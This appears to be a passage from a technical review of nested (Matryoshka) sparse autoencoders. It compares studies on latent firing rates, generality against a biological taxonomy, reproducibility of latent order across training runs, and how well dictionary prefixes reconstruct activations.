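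The activation rate drops about sevenfold between the first block and the second. The loss imposes no order within a block, so there is no reason to expect latent 10 to fire more often than latent 2,000. Cutting the dictionary at position 1,000 would therefore remove many of its most frequently active latents.

Bussmann and colleagues attribute the higher firing rates of early latents to the number of reconstructions that use them. That number only falls from five to four at the first boundary, so it can't explain a sevenfold drop by itself. The rest probably comes from how unevenly latents fire in any sparse dictionary. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* measured firing rates in ordinary TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. When the latents are ranked by firing rate, the rate is roughly proportional to one over the rank in the middle of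 the range, and falls faster among the rarest latents.

If this rule held exactly for 36,864 latents with an L0 of 32 and no firing rate above 100%, and the latents were sorted by rate, the five prefixes would have L0 values of about 23, 25, 28, 30 and 32, almost the same as the measured ones. The comparison is rough, because the fitted dictionaries come from a different layer and the rule fails for rare latents. But it suggests that nested training mostly moves frequent latents to the front and does not make the distribution of rates much more unequal.

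The progressive-coding experiments also measured mean squared activation by position, which is the quantity the loss sorts in theory. It had a plateau for each block in a nested dictionary with three fixed prefixes, and was more even across positions in an ordinary dictionary. In a third dictionary, trained with prefix lengths drawn uniformly at random, it was concentrated in the first latents. Uniform draws separate neighbouring positions equally often throughout the dictionary, whereas Nabeshima's Pareto draws separate them mainly at the start.

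The same experiments sorted the latents of an ordinary dictionary after training, either by mean squared activation or by firing rate. Keeping only the first latents gave a better reconstruction at every prefix length when they were sorted by mean squared activation. This agrees with the theory that a latent that fires rarely but strongly can belong early in the order.

### Are early latents more general?

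A parent feature fires at least as often as its child, but activation rate only indicates generality among related concepts. A latent for the word "the" is narrower than a latent for chemistry but fires far more often in ordinary text. The rates in the table would look the same if the first block held mostly latents for common words and punctuation marks.

Nabeshima tested generality against TinyStories dictionaries with 30 to 10,000 latents, assuming that latents in small dictionaries represent broad concepts. For each of these latents, Nabeshima found the latent in a 25,000-latent dictionary with the most strongly correlated activations, then averaged the correlations. In the nested dictionary, the closest match to the "female words" latent had a correlation of 0.98. In the ordinary dictionary of the same size and L0, the closest match fired only on variants of "she".

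That example is hand-picked, but the averages show the same pattern. At most places in the model, the nested dictionaries matched the smaller references better than ordinary dictionaries did at the same L0. The exceptions were the two earliest places tested, the input to the first transformer block and the output of the first attention layer. Activations that early mostly encode which token is present, so they may contain few broad concepts to preserve.

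This test has two weaknesses as evidence about position:

- **The search covers the whole dictionary.** A match at position 20,000 counts as much as one at position 20, so a high average shows that broad latents survive somewhere.
- **The references have faults of their own.** Narrow dictionaries hedge the most, so a nested dictionary could match a 30-latent reference partly because its short prefixes mix features in the same way.

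Nabeshima noted that the weaker activations of nested latents sometimes seemed harder to interpret than those of ordinary latents, and that small dictionaries had the same problem to some extent.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested indirectly for general concepts inside specific latents by training a second sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's decoder directions. It had a quarter as many latents as the dictionary, with about four active per direction. If the directions for "Lily" and "Sue" both contain "female", the second autoencoder can represent that shared part with one latent. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% for the nested one. This share grew with dictionary size for BatchTopK and stayed roughly constant for nested training. So the specific latents in a nested dictionary repeat less of what other latents represent,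 as expected if general concepts have their own latents. However, the test does not show where those general latents are in the dictionary, and 42% is still a large shared part.

Interpretability scores by block are weaker evidence because the differences are close to the noise that Chanin measured. In the dictionary of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, latents in the short prefixes scored slightly higher than matched BatchTopK latents, and later latents scored slightly lower. All the scores were between 0.84 and 0.88.

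*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* found a much larger difference with another method. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each sampled latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.74 for the shortest prefix and 0.57 for the longest. The longest prefix includes the shortest and is four times its size, so if the sample represented all latents equally, those outside the shortest prefix averaged only about 0.51. In a second test, the model judged whether highlighted tokens really activated the latent. Scores were again higher for the first latents and dropped quickly after them.

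Short training may have widened that gap, because rare latents need the most data and these dictionaries were trained on 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used. Both studies measured how easily a language model can describe a latent, which is different from how general it is. For example, a latent that fires only on "Lily" is specific but easy to describe.

### A test against a biological taxonomy

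Measuring generality directly requires a hierarchy of concepts that does not come from the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses biological taxonomy. It trains a Matryoshka dictionary on a vision-language model's representations of images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things labelled by species. The dictionary's levels have 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, chosen to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection.

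For each latent, the experiment takes the 16 images that activate it most strongly. For every pair of these images, it finds the smallest taxonomic group containing both species, then averages the depths of these groups. A larger average depth means a more specific latent.

| Level | Latents | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 69 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 359 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 1,536 | 4.06 |

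Average depth rises with level overall, which supports the claim that earlier latents are more general. The trend is weak, however, because the averages span only about one taxonomic rank. They would span about four, from kingdom to family, if the levels matched the taxonomy. The first level is also more specific than the second, although an average over three latents is very noisy.

The method may underestimate how general some latents are. For example, it would class a latent that responds to all birds as a duck latent if its 16 strongest activations were on ducks. Nobody has published a comparable test for language, which could use a word hierarchy.

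### Does another run give the same order?

Two dictionaries can have the same latents in different orders, or similar orders with poorly matched latents. Wang and colleagues therefore used two measures to compare dictionaries trained from different random starts. Stability is the average cosine similarity of the matched latents, which was the recovery score in their synthetic experiments. Orderedness now compares the latents' positions in the two runs.

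In their main test, Wang and colleagues trained each design from nine random starts, which gives 36 pairs of dictionaries per design. Each dictionary had 4,096 latents and a K of 80, and reconstructed activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Ordered SAEs, which give every prefix length some weight, reconstructed slightly worse than the Matryoshka dictionaries, so the team compared checkpoints with similar losses. They computed both measures for prefixes of increasing length.

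With fixed prefixes, orderedness was close to 0 within the first block of 128 latents, as expected, because those latents are interchangeable under the loss. Orderedness jumped to about 0.5 once the prefix extended past that block.

A value of 0.5 is well below the roughly 0.83 that perfect agreement on the blocks would give, as in the synthetic case. The 0.83 figure applies if all the blocks have the same proportions as in the main dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, as the first block does. Many matched latents must therefore fall in different blocks in different runs. Some of the shortfall probably comes from latents with no real counterpart, whose pairings are close to arbitrary.

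The Ordered SAEs reached almost 0.8. Their early latents were also more stable than those of the random-prefix dictionaries, but this advantage disappeared between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, they were less stable on average than either Matryoshka design.

The second set of experiments suggests why the late latents match poorly. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, on text from the Pile and Dolma. When two Ordered SAEs started from the same random weights but trained on different text, orderedness over the full dictionary was close to 1.0 and stability was about 0.8. The order over the full dictionary had barely changed from the starting weights. Late latents in an Ordered SAE get little training and stay near their random starting points, so they match between runs only when the runs share a starting point.

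With different random starts, the results on Pythia-70M were as follows:

- **Ordered SAEs** were more ordered than both Matryoshka designs beyond the first 128 latents. They were more stable than the random-prefix version only up to about that point.
- **Fixed prefixes** gave more stable latents than Ordered SAEs, in a less consistent order.
- **Changing the training text** as well as the random start lowered both measures by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

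For most uses, it matters more that a latent reappears in a second dictionary than that it has the same position there, because a researcher can find it by searching for its direction. Position matters when someone cuts the dictionary to a prefix, and even then the latent only needs to fall in the same block.

Wang and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes. They inserted latents from a 65,536-latent dictionary one at a time into a 4,096-latent dictionary and counted how many reduced the error. A reduction would mean that the smaller dictionary had lacked that latent's information. The error fell for 74% of latents with BatchTopK, 53% with random prefixes and 34% with Ordered SAEs. They conclude that small Ordered SAEs leave less out. But a barely trained latent would not reduce the error either, and the large Ordered SAE probably has many of these.

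### Frequent latents and reproducible latents

Studies of ordinary dictionaries show only a weak link between how often a latent fires and whether it recurs from run to run, so the high firing rate of early latents is only weak evidence that they recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents which reappear across random starts are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the others. The stable latents are also more general on average. Their descriptions more often mention phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meaning, while those of unstable latents more often mention capital letters, punctuation or parts of words.

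Stable and unstable latents overlap heavily in firing rate, even though their averages differ. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three random starts. They counted a latent as stable if both other runs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. With a K of 64 and a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable. Firing rate alone predicted which latents were stable with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average similarity of a latent's decoder direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary was a better predictor, with a score of 0.82.

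Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They tested no nested dictionaries, and crowding may predict recurrence differently there because nested training produces decoder directions that are less similar to one another.

The 197 core latents of Martin-Linares and Ling do not show that early nested latents recur, because each round started with the frozen encoder weights from the round before and did not have to rediscover those latents. Their encoder directions did remain useful after the decoder, the encoder offsets and all the other latents had started again from random values. A core latent's threshold and firing rate could still change between rounds.

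The number of latents that carried over from one round to the next also depended strongly on sparsity. In trials of four rounds each, few carried over at K values from 20 to 80, and training could collapse at 640. Many more carried over at intermediate values, so Martin-Linares and Ling chose 320. Most published comparisons of nested dictionaries use an L0 of around 40, within the range where few latents carried over.

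### A prefix as a dictionary of its own

If the order is useful, a prefix should work as a smaller dictionary. The prefixes of the 36,864-latent dictionary explained less variance than BatchTopK dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues trained separately at the same sizes and L0 values. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a better result for prefixes. It trains nested TopK dictionaries on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, and ordinary dictionaries at each of those sizes. It also sorts the latents of the ordinary dictionaries by mean squared activation.

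At full size, the nested dictionaries reconstructed about as well as ordinary ones. When cut to their first latents, they reconstructed better than the sorted ordinary dictionaries at every length. The first 16,384 latents of a 65,536-latent dictionary, whether nested or sorted, also reconstructed better than an ordinary dictionary trained with 16,384 latents. The first 16,384 latents of a sorted 32,768-latent dictionary did better still, so cutting a dictionary to a quarter of its size harms reconstruction more than cutting it to half.

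The two studies set the number of active latents in a prefix differently. Bussmann and colleagues kept the number of active latents each prefix had in training, so 22 of the 32 active latents were among the first 2,304. The progressive-coding experiments reduce K in proportion to prefix length, which would have allowed only two active latents in the same prefix. The shortest prefix is also a sixteenth of the dictionary in one study and a quarter in the other. Prefixes therefore do well when they are a fairly large part of the dictionary, and nobody has run both tests on the same dictionaries.

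Sorting an existing dictionary requires no training and leaves its latents unchanged, whereas nested training took about 25% longer per step. The ordinary dictionaries also scored higher on the description tests. But sorting keeps any absorption in the large dictionary, so shortening the sorted dictionary can remove the only latent that marks Lily as a female name. Nested training avoids much of this problem.
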